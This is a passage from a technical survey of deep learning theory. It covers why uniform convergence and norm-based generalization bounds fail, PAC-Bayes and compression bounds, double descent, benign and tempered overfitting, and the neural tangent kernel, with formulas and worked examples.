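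In one experiment, networks with five layers of 1,024 units were trained on different numbers of MNIST images until 99 percent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training images. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$, and two bounds based on spectral norms grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, using 16 times as much data would reduce test error by a factor of about 3.3 and increase the bounds by a factor of about 6.6 or more.

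This is a more serious problem than a large constant. Even the old bounds based on counting parameters shrink as the dataset grows. The new ones replaced the parameter count with norms that grow during training, and the norms grew faster than the $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator. However, the networks updated their weights after every example, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behave better with larger batches. So the experiment shows that these bounds can go up while the error goes down, but not that they always grow with more data.

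### How memorized noise defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter argued that uniform convergence itself was the problem, and built an example simple enough to prove it. Each input has a signal part with few coordinates and a noise part with many. For a label $y = \pm 1$, the signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector with squared length $1/m$. The noise part consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $32/D$, so its squared length is close to 32.

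The learner is a linear classifier that starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become $2mu$, which point in the right direction. Its noise weights become the sum of the noise in all the training examples, each multiplied by its label. To see how it performs, multiply its output by the correct label, so that a positive score means a correct answer. If $D = 1{,}024\,m$, the scores are roughly these:

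| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| In the training set, with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

A training example scores highly because the classifier has memorized its noise. A new example has unrelated noise, which nearly cancels out, so the classifier misclassifies only about three in 100,000 new examples. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the signal and label unchanged, the classifier misclassifies all of the altered examples.

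Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely to arise as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all training sets the bound has to cover both the original and its reversed version. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near zero but an error of 100 percent on the reversed set, so the bound on the gap between the two errors must be close to 100 percentage points.

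In this example, uniform convergence fails even when the class contains only classifiers that this learner would produce and that have tiny true errors. This is the most favorable form of the natural plan after the random-label experiments, which was to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training finds.

The file-size bound also fails here. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so the bound has a two-sided version that is almost as tight. The two-sided limit must be close to 100 points here, so no code fixed in advance can describe a typical one of these classifiers in much less than 2.9 bits per training example, the length at which the bound becomes vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter similarly show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples.

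To see whether this happens in ordinary training, they drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. As the number of training examples $m$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point, even though these points follow the same distribution as the training set.

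The decision boundary bulged around each training point, far enough to enclose the matching point on the other sphere. Near random new points, it usually ran between the spheres, as it should. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one. The sphere experiment supports this for one artificial task. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

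### Replies to the counterexample

The counterexample depends on the error on the reversed training set being far above the true error. A gap in this direction is harmless, because a guarantee only has to prevent the true error from being far above the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover a purely one-sided version of uniform convergence. In their example a one-sided bound would be tiny, because every classifier in the class has a tiny true error, but knowing this requires already knowing that the classifiers generalize. They add that existing techniques bound both directions and aren't easy to make one-sided.

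A classical theorem establishes that a class is learnable under every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that this is consistent with the fact that uniform convergence can fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) proposed applying uniform convergence to a stand-in for the trained model. The trained model's generalization gap is the sum of three terms: the stand-in's generalization gap, the trained model's true error minus the stand-in's, and the stand-in's training error minus the trained model's. Uniform convergence only has to bound the first term.

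Their clearest example uses strings of $2d$ bits, labeled by whether at most half the bits are ones. The learner is wrong only on strings made by flipping every bit of a training string, so it almost never makes a mistake on new data but fails completely on the flipped training set. The stand-in learner replaces the first $k$ bits of each training string with random ones, redrawn for every prediction. It has the same true error on average, but it no longer reliably fails on the flipped set. With 40-bit strings, 1,000 examples and 20 replaced bits, their formula bounds the original learner's expected gap between training error and true error at about 0.7 percentage points.

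With this stand-in, uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation of generalization. But to construct it, Negrea and colleagues had to know which details of the learner were irrelevant, and for a real network that is much of what needs explaining.

In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead compared only models with zero training error. This avoids the reversal trick, because a classifier that fails on the reversed set is excluded when that set is the training data. They studied linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well (benign overfitting). In the simplest form of their result, every weight vector that fits the $n$ examples exactly and has length at most $B$ has expected squared error of at most about $B^2T/n$, where $T$ is the average squared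 length of an input.

When the inputs vary in many more than $n$ directions of comparable strength, the shortest exact fit has length at most about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector. Substituting this for $B$ gives

$$\Big(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\Big)^2,$$

which approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible error, if the second term goes to zero. The constant matters here. A bound twice as large would only limit the error to twice the noise level.

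In *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020), Bartlett and Long had shown that bounds of a commonly proved type must sometimes be very loose for this same shortest fit. Koehler and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their result, because those bounds cannot use the fact that the training error is zero. Their result is a success for uniform convergence, but they prove it only for linear models with Gaussian data.

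### Comparing many measures at once

In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings. They tested how well each of more than 40 complexity measures ranked the networks by generalization gap. Several measures based on norms tended to rank the networks in the wrong order. Measures of how much one can perturb the weights without raising the training error did better.

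Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues then objected that averages over many networks can hide failures. A measure that explains generalization should correctly predict whether generalization improves or worsens, whichever setting changes. They found that every measure did no better than chance for some change of settings. So a measure can be useful for comparing networks on average without capturing why they differ.

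Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that part of this failure is unavoidable. A network that fits its training data could still be right or wrong about images it hasn't seen. Any formula computed from the network and its training data gives the same number in both cases, even though the true errors differ. They proved that if the VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, every such formula misses the true error by about 12.5 percentage points or more for at least 49 percent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

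Letting the formula depend on the training method helps only partly. A parity function, for example, labels an input by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, but they can agree on a small training set. A learner that does well on one family of parities will choose a member of that family even when the true parity lies outside it, and its error is then 50 percent instead of zero. Because the training data can be the same in both cases, the formula gives the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

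The theorems concern bounds that are tight for every distribution, so they don't rule out a bound that is tight for photographs and loose for parity functions. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about the data or the algorithm, and recommend working on specific combinations of the two. They also acknowledge that people disagree about which published bounds their first theorem covers.

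### Informative bounds and the networks they describe

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed an informative bound for a network with far more weights than training examples. They replaced each weight of a trained network with a Gaussian distribution, then adjusted the distributions to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound on the randomized network's error. The task was to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, where guessing is wrong about half the time. For a network with about 472,000 weights, the bound was 16.1 percent, while the randomized network's test error was 3.4 percent and the original network's was 1.8 percent. When the labels were random, and so could not be predicted better than by guessing, the bound was above 100 percent.

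The bounds later improved. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who showed with at least 95 percent confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the best of Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks was wrong on 10.7 percent of test images. But the 16.6 percent bound relies on a prior fitted to part of the training data, which makes it somewhat like a test on the rest of that data. With a prior fixed before seeing any data, the bound was about 58 percent.

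Lotfi and colleagues then studied language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, in a way that kept its weights easy to compress. Guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Their bound on the loss was 12.1 bits for the compressible model and a vacuous 70.8 bits for an ordinarily trained one. An ordinary GPT-2 of this size achieves roughly 4.5 bits on similar text. The compressible model's bound is therefore informative, but it leaves most of the model's performance unexplained.

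Marc Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied language models whose size and training data grow together in the proportion that makes the best use of computing power. Their bound depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies, and how much performance the model loses when its weights are rounded. As models grow, the first stays constant and the other two shrink, so the bound on the gap between training and test loss also shrinks. This comes closer to explaining a trend than a bound for a single model does. However, large language models often see most of their training text only once, so their loss on each new batch is already close to a test result.

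Some of these bounds apply to a compressed or randomized version of the network, and their implications for the original aren't obvious. But if the two networks disagree on 1 percent of new inputs, the original's true error is at most one percentage point higher than the other's. Researchers can measure this disagreement on new inputs without labels. The result is a guarantee for the original, but not an explanation of why its extra details are harmless. In the signal-and-noise example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with a good bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original.

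Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, that compressibility is itself informative about generalization, and that the newer bounds for models with billions of parameters don't rely on this kind of compression. Compressibility does seem informative to the extent that it separates networks that generalize from those that don't, and the random-label results suggest that it does so in at least one important case.

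### Whether the old frameworks were enough

Wilson's wider argument is that large networks have an inductive bias toward simple solutions, which Wilson calls soft because it rules nothing out. A high-degree polynomial can behave the same way when it is fitted with a penalty of the form $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$, which penalizes the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. It fits a straight line if the data lie on one, but can still use the higher powers to fit pure noise. In experiments with 10 to 100 training points, a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial, whether the underlying curve was simple or complicated.

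A bias toward simple solutions can also come from sources other than penalties. Wilson describes an experiment in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found some with low training loss. These networks generalized about as well as networks trained in the usual way. If most of the weights that fit the data well give simple solutions, the training method doesn't have to favor them. Wilson also notes that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, can fit partly random CIFAR-10 labels exactly and still predict fairly well, as neural networks can.

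This is a good reply to the claim that the random-label experiments refuted learning theory. Zhang and colleagues discussed VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and stability, but not PAC-Bayes bounds, and wrote that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such enormous networks are simple. Description length is such a measure, and the bounds based on it differ between real and random labels. But applying the old theorems still required finding short descriptions of real networks, and the classifier in the signal-and-noise example has no sufficiently short description.

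Koehler, Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues all published results on generalization bounds after the papers of 2016 and 2019, so some alignment researchers are wrong to conclude that those papers ended the attempt to explain deep learning with such bounds. That conclusion is about right for bounds that depend only on the class of networks, and for the hope that two-sided uniform convergence alone would explain ordinary training.

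Neither side explains why training produces networks that compress well. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks are more compressible after training, and calls the reason an open question. Without an answer, these bounds are no more help than a test set in choosing between untried designs.

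## Double descent and the theory that followed it

In textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling and then rising. In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers measured the curve well past the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly, which is called interpolation. Test error fell, rose to a peak near that size, and then fell again, a pattern now known as double descent. Theorists explained the peak in simple models within months.

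### Peaks in model size, training time and data

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) starts with a model that is easy to train perfectly. The model computes $N$ random wave-shaped functions of an image of a digit and predicts the digit from a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights in the sum. When many sets of weights fit the data exactly, training picks the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights).

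With 10,000 MNIST digits for training, test error followed the textbook U as the number of functions $N$ grew, first falling and then rising to a peak at $N = 10{,}000$. At that point the model had just enough functions to fit the training labels, and it could not classify new digits. With more functions, the error dropped below the bottom of the U, and a version with infinitely many functions did best.

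Two-layer networks behaved similarly. When they were trained on 4,000 digits in ten categories, their test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of categories), or about 50 hidden units. Belkin and colleagues also found double descent in random forests and boosted trees. They reasoned that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate a dataset like ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand categories, so many ImageNet networks could still be on the classical side of the peak. That rule doesn't seem to carry over to ImageNet, because Inception V3 has far fewer than a billion parameters and still fitted 95 percent of random ImageNet labels in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

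In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for double descent in the networks that engineers were using. They trained ResNets (deep image networks with shortcuts between layers) and simpler five-layer image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers on translation. In many runs they added label noise by giving up to 20 percent of the training images a wrong label. Test error peaked where the networks could only just fit their training data, and more label noise moved the peak toward larger networks and made it higher. Without added noise, CIFAR-10 mostly gave a plateau instead of a peak, but CIFAR-100 and the translation tasks still had one.

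The same thing happened when training time or the amount of data varied. As a large ResNet trained for thousands of passes over noisy CIFAR-10 data, its test error fell, rose and fell again. For some sizes of transformer, training on 18,000 sentences gave worse translations than training on 4,000.

To cover all three cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero error. They conjectured that making a procedure more complex helps when this number is well below or well above the size of the training set, and may hurt when the two are about equal. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't locate the peak, because they don't depend on the true labels or the length of training. But the conjecture is imprecise, because Nakkiran and colleagues used a rule of thumb to set "close to zero"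 at 10 percent and could not specify the width of the region around the peak.

### A formula for the peak

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, reproduced the peak in linear regression. Suppose that each of $n$ examples has $p$ independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the squares of the true weights add up to $r^2$. The learner picks the least-squares fit with the smallest norm. Write $\gamma = p/n$ for the number of parameters per example. When $n$ and $p$ are large, the excess risk, meaning the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, is

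$$\sigma^2\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for } \gamma<1, \qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for } \gamma>1.$$

For Gaussian features, the derivation is short. Let $X$ be the $n \times p$ matrix of training inputs. When $p < n$, all the excess risk comes from label noise and equals $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. That trace averages $p/(n-p-1)$, which tends to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. When $p > n$, the same calculation with $n$ and $p$ exchanged gives $1/(\gamma-1)$.

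The other term arises because the smallest exact fit always lies in the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. A random space of that size captures on average a fraction $n/p = 1/\gamma$ of the squared length of the true weight vector, and the learner misses the rest. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, the formula gives:

| Parameters per example ($\gamma$) | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
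|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The peak comes from noise. When there are as many parameters as examples, exactly one set of weights fits the data, and those weights may have to be huge. Suppose two training inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, both have true label 0, but noise turns the second label into 1. The inputs differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so that feature's weight has to be 10, and the model then predicts 10 for the new input $(1, 1)$.

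With a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, the exact fit with the smallest weights puts about 1 on the new feature and 0.1 on the old one. Its prediction for $(1, 1, 1)$ is about 1.1. Past the peak, extra features let the model fit the same noise with smaller weights.

The formula also implies that more data can hurt. With 1,000 features, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 909 lowers $\gamma$ from 2 to 1.1 and triples the excess risk. The transformers later showed the same effect, which supports the model because Belkin and colleagues had varied only the size of their models.

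### What makes very large models win

The formula doesn't explain why anyone would want a very large model. In the example above, predicting 0 for every input has an excess risk of 5, and the fitted model is only slightly better at ten parameters per training example. Its lowest excess risk past the peak is about 3.5, near $\gamma = 1.8$, while a small model's is close to zero. This is because the calculation assumes that the whole signal is available to a model of any size, so extra features provide no additional signal.

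Hastie and colleagues get an advantage for larger models by changing that assumption. In one version, the model has access to only some of the relevant features, and the share of the signal it misses shrinks as $(1+\gamma)^{-a}$. With $a = 1$ and the same $r^2$ and $\sigma^2$, every model smaller than the one at the peak does worse than predicting 0. The best model has about five parameters per example, but its excess risk is still 4.6, and models larger than that do worse.

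In another version, which behaves more like neural networks, each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that determine the label. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, and past the peak the error keeps falling however large the model gets. Real data may well be like this, since neighboring pixels in a photograph, for example, carry overlapping information about the object it shows. However, Hastie and colleagues chose these cases to reproduce and explain behavior that others had already observed. Their features are also fixed, whereas a neural network usually learns its own.

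The peak also depends on the learner. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights, and with the best penalty it has lower error than the smallest exact fit at every $\gamma$ in the basic model. In the version with missing features, ridge regression with the best penalty has its lowest error near $\gamma = 1$, where the unpenalized fit has its highest.

### Benign overfitting

A large model that fits noisy labels exactly has absorbed all the noise, so it is surprising that its predictions can be nearly as good as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for the smallest exact fit. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). Let $k$ be the smallest number for which the variances after the first $k$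 add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. If $k$ is small enough compared with $n$, the noise adds an excess risk of $\sigma^2$ times

$$\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}, \qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2},$$

up to a constant factor. $R_k$ is roughly the number of weak directions, counting them fully only if their variances are similar. For the signal to survive, the total variance must also be small compared with $n\lambda_1$.

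Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak ones with variance 0.00001. Then $k = 10$, $k/n = 0.01$ and $n/R_k = 0.001$, so fitting the noise adds about 1 percent of the noise variance to the expected test error, up to the constant. The million weak directions have a total variance of 10 and act like a mild ridge penalty, which shrinks the strong weights by about 1 percent. Each weak direction absorbs a tiny share of the noise, and on a new input these shares nearly cancel. Nagarajan and Kolter's signal-and-noise classifier works much the same way.

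Benign overfitting requires many more unimportant directions than examples. It is common when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, it occurs only under very narrow conditions. Variances that fall as $1/(k\ln^2(k+1))$ allow it, but variances that fall as $1/k^{1.01}$ do not. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their assumptions fail even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to deep learning.

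Later work found benign overfitting to be more fragile still. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, showed that it generally fails in linear regression when the true relationship isn't linear, though it holds up better in classification. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that it can also depend on the exact shape of the data distribution. When the learner minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares, Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different results.

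Real networks usually fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained a large ResNet to tell animals from vehicles, with some training labels flipped. As the training set grew, test error leveled off above the best possible value, and it leveled off higher when more labels were flipped. They call this tempered overfitting. With benign overfitting, the harm from the flipped labels would have vanished. A simple example of tempered overfitting is a learner that copies the label of the nearest training example. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, it is wrong about 10 percent of the time, however much data it has.

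They also studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. If the relevant variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}$, their theory gives a lasting excess risk of $\alpha - 1$ times the noise variance. At $\alpha = 1.01$ the excess is only 1 percent of the noise variance, so failing the strict test for benign overfitting need not matter much in practice. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the difference between benign and tempered overfitting in terms of information. Every exact fit stores the same amount of label noise, but the two kinds of overfitting differ in how much of that noise affects predictions on new inputs.

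### The earlier discovery

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter replying to Belkin and colleagues, traced the peak to 1989. That year F. Vallet and colleagues published experiments with the smallest-norm linear fit on artificial data. They varied the number of examples instead of the number of features, and test error peaked when the number of examples equaled the number of features. They also showed that regularization helped. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many features, that this fit improves as soon as the ratio of examples to features moves away from 1. By 2000 Robert Duin had published curves for real data that look much like the double descent curves of 2018.

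Researchers in the statistical physics of learning did anticipate the peak, but for linear models. The 1990 result concerned a learner close to the one in the basic formula, which has no advantage at very large sizes, so it gave no reason to expect very large neural networks to predict well.

Belkin and colleagues suggest that learning theorists overlooked double descent because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or used regularization, which hides the peak. The peak is also narrow, and early stopping usually kept neural networks from reaching it. Caruana and colleagues stopped early, and the student networks of Lawrence and colleagues never fitted their data exactly, so neither group was likely to see it. *Fit without fear* (2021) adds that reluctance to overfit kept people from exploring exact fits that would have predicted well.

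The choice of learner and error measure probably mattered too. Loog and colleagues note that linear support vector machines, which theorists studied intensively, show no such peak in the older experiments. Statisticians also often measured error at the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, point out that there can be no second descent on this measure. Every model that fits the training data exactly repeats the training labels at those inputs, so its excess error is the variance of the noise in those labels, whatever the size of the model.

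### Is it really the same axis?

Curth and colleagues also argue that double descent outside deep learning never contradicted the U-shaped curve. In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first grew a single tree until it fitted the data, and then averaged more and more full-sized trees. Both steps add parameters, but growing a fixed number of trees makes test error follow a U or level off, while adding trees of a fixed size makes it fall. The peak appears where the experimenter switches from growing trees to adding them, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

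A similar switch occurs in linear regression. Once there are more features than the $n$ examples, the exact fit with the smallest norm equals an ordinary least-squares fit to $n$ combinations of the features, chosen without looking at the labels. Further features improve these combinations but don't increase their number. Curth and colleagues alternated between fitting more combinations and adding more raw features, which produced curves with several peaks, including some in models that had not interpolated.

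They then replaced the parameter count with an effective one. All these models predict a new input $x$'s label with a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights $s_1(x), \dots, s_n(x)$. The effective number of parameters is $n\sum_i s_i(x)^2$, averaged over test inputs. For example, a learner that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training points has $n/k$ effective parameters. Past the peak this number falls, and plotting test error against it gives a U-shaped curve again.

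This is a good defense of the idea behind the U-shaped curve, but it doesn't justify the old advice to keep the parameter count low. The effective number of parameters also measures how strongly noise in the training labels affects predictions, so it is close to a measure of variance. One can compute it only after training the model, so it is of limited use for choosing a model's size in advance.

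Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended their measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that it also fell past the interpolation point when computed on test data. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) had already proposed another measure, effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the training data determine. Among networks with near-zero training loss, lower effective dimensionality correlated with better generalization.

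Curth and colleagues object that this count doesn't fall past the peak in linear regression, so it can't be the explanation there. Wilson shows it falling in both a linear model and a ResNet. They may disagree because they set up their linear models differently. Wilson also reports that PAC-Bayes bounds can follow the second descent, since larger models can be more compressible.

### One pass over the data

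Engineers were already building very large networks when these papers appeared, and double descent gave them little new advice. Nakkiran and colleagues did warn that if a network can only just fit its training set, small changes to its size or training may have unexpected effects. But most of the peaks disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment, which many engineers already tried to do. The only exception they reported was ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise.

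The peak should matter even less for a large language model that sees most of its text only once. Such a model never gets close to zero training error, so by the conjecture of Nakkiran and colleagues it stays on the side of the peak where larger models do better. In the closest experimental comparison, Mallinar and colleagues trained the same small classifier on MNIST with noisy labels in two ways. After a single pass over the data, the harm from the noise faded as the training set grew, but after training to an exact fit it persisted. This result may not carry over to language models. Training a large model for many passes over a small, noisy dataset could still bring the peak back.

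*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) uses double descent as a case study and reaches a similar view of its direct practical relevance. But it credits the phenomenon with prompting a rule for setting learning rates layer by layer, new measures of complexity, and a broader reassessment of beliefs about overfitting.

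## Infinitely wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The linear models that reproduce double descent have fixed features, and training only changes how much weight each feature gets. In 2018 theorists proved that a deep neural network becomes a model of this kind as its layers grow infinitely wide. They could then describe exactly how gradient descent trains such a network and what the trained network predicts on new data. Experiments later showed that the networks people use in practice learn differently.

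### A random network before training

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the function each unit applies (a ReLU, for example) and every weight starts as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In 1994 Radford Neal worked out what such a network computes before any training when $n$ is very large. The output for a given input is a sum of $n$ independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt n$, and dividing by $\sqrt n$ keeps the output at around one unit.

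The outputs for several inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the random function $f$ is called a Gaussian process. The covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is the average of $\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')$ over the random weights. In 2017 and 2018 two groups extended the result to deep networks, where one computes the covariance layer by layer.

Conditioning this random function on the training labels gives Bayesian predictions from a formula, without training a network. But the covariance depends only on the architecture and the spread of the initial weights. Infinitely wide Bayesian networks therefore cannot learn representations of their data, as Aitchison (2019) pointed out in *Why bigger is not always better*.

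### From gradient descent to kernel regression

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, dealt with networks trained by gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for all the weights and $\theta_0$ for their initial values. If the weights stay close to where they started, then

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The entries of the gradient act as fixed features of $x$, and the movements of the weights are their coefficients. The right-hand side is therefore a linear regression with as many features as the network has weights, although it is still a complicated function of $x$.

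Suppose training reduces the squared error $\frac12\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)^2$ in tiny steps. Each step moves the weights along $-\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)\nabla f(x_j)$. To find the effect on the output at any input $x$, we take the inner product of this movement with $\nabla f(x)$:

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_j K(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x').$$

$K$, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), measures how much correcting the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. This equation holds for any network trained this way, but $K$ normally changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers widen, $K$ at the start of training approaches a fixed function, and it stays close to that function during training.

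With $K$ fixed, we can solve the equation. Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training examples. Each eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ is a pattern of errors across the training set, and the error in that pattern shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For instance, if two examples have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so the network learns the average of their labels nine times as fast as the difference. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason for early stopping, since the slow patterns are more likely to be noise.

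If the initial output is zero, the fully trained network predicts

$$f(x)=\mathbf k(x)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y,$$

where $\mathbf k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $\mathbf y$ lists the labels. This is ordinary kernel regression.

### How tiny changes add up

A wide network can learn while its weights barely move because the small changes all push the output in the same direction, whereas the contributions of the initial weights mostly cancel. Suppose the network above has 10,000 hidden units, each of which outputs $+1$ or $-1$ on some input. The derivative of the output with respect to each outgoing weight $a_i$ is then $\pm 1/\sqrt n$, or $\pm 0.01$. To raise the output by 1, gradient descent can move every outgoing weight by 0.01 in the helpful direction. Each change adds $0.01\times 0.01$ to the output, and 10,000 of them add up to 1. The weights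 started with a typical size of 1, so each has moved by about 1 percent.

The incoming weights $w_i$ also move by about $1/\sqrt n$, so each hidden unit computes nearly what it did before. The kernel of this network is

$$K(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_i\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x')+(x\cdot x')\,\frac1n\sum_i a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x').$$

Both sums are averages over many random units, so in a wide network they are close to their expected values, and changing every weight by 1 percent hardly affects them. For ReLU units and inputs of length 1, the limiting kernel is 1 for identical inputs and about 0.16 for perpendicular ones, regardless of what the inputs represent or how people have labeled them.

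The first sum comes from training the outgoing weights and is the same as the covariance in Neal's result. The second comes from training the incoming weights. Individual weights in every layer barely move in this limit, but Jacot and colleagues note that the lower layers still contribute to learning through their combined effect. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 forum post, incorrectly states that only the last layer's weights change noticeably.

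### What the theory delivered

If $\mathbf K$ has no zero eigenvalues, training provably shrinks every part of the training error to zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that $\mathbf K$ meets this condition for distinct inputs of equal length and most common choices of $\phi$. Together these results answer Breiman's question about poor local minima, but only for extremely wide networks.

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves that a finite network's kernel is close to the infinite-width limit at the start of training if every layer has at least about $L^6/\epsilon^4$ units, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error as a fraction of the kernel's maximum. For three hidden layers and an error of 10 percent, that is about 7 million units per layer, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, networks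 get close to the limit with far fewer units.

The theory also predicts how test error falls as the training set grows. From about 2020, several groups derived formulas for kernel regression based on the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ over the whole distribution of inputs. Let $v_j$ be the strength of the $j$th pattern in the true function, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. With $n$ now standing for the number of training examples, and with no ridge penalty, the expected squared error on a new noisy label is approximately

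$$\frac{\sigma^2+\sum_j(1-L_j)^2v_j^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_j L_j^2},\qquad L_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa},$$

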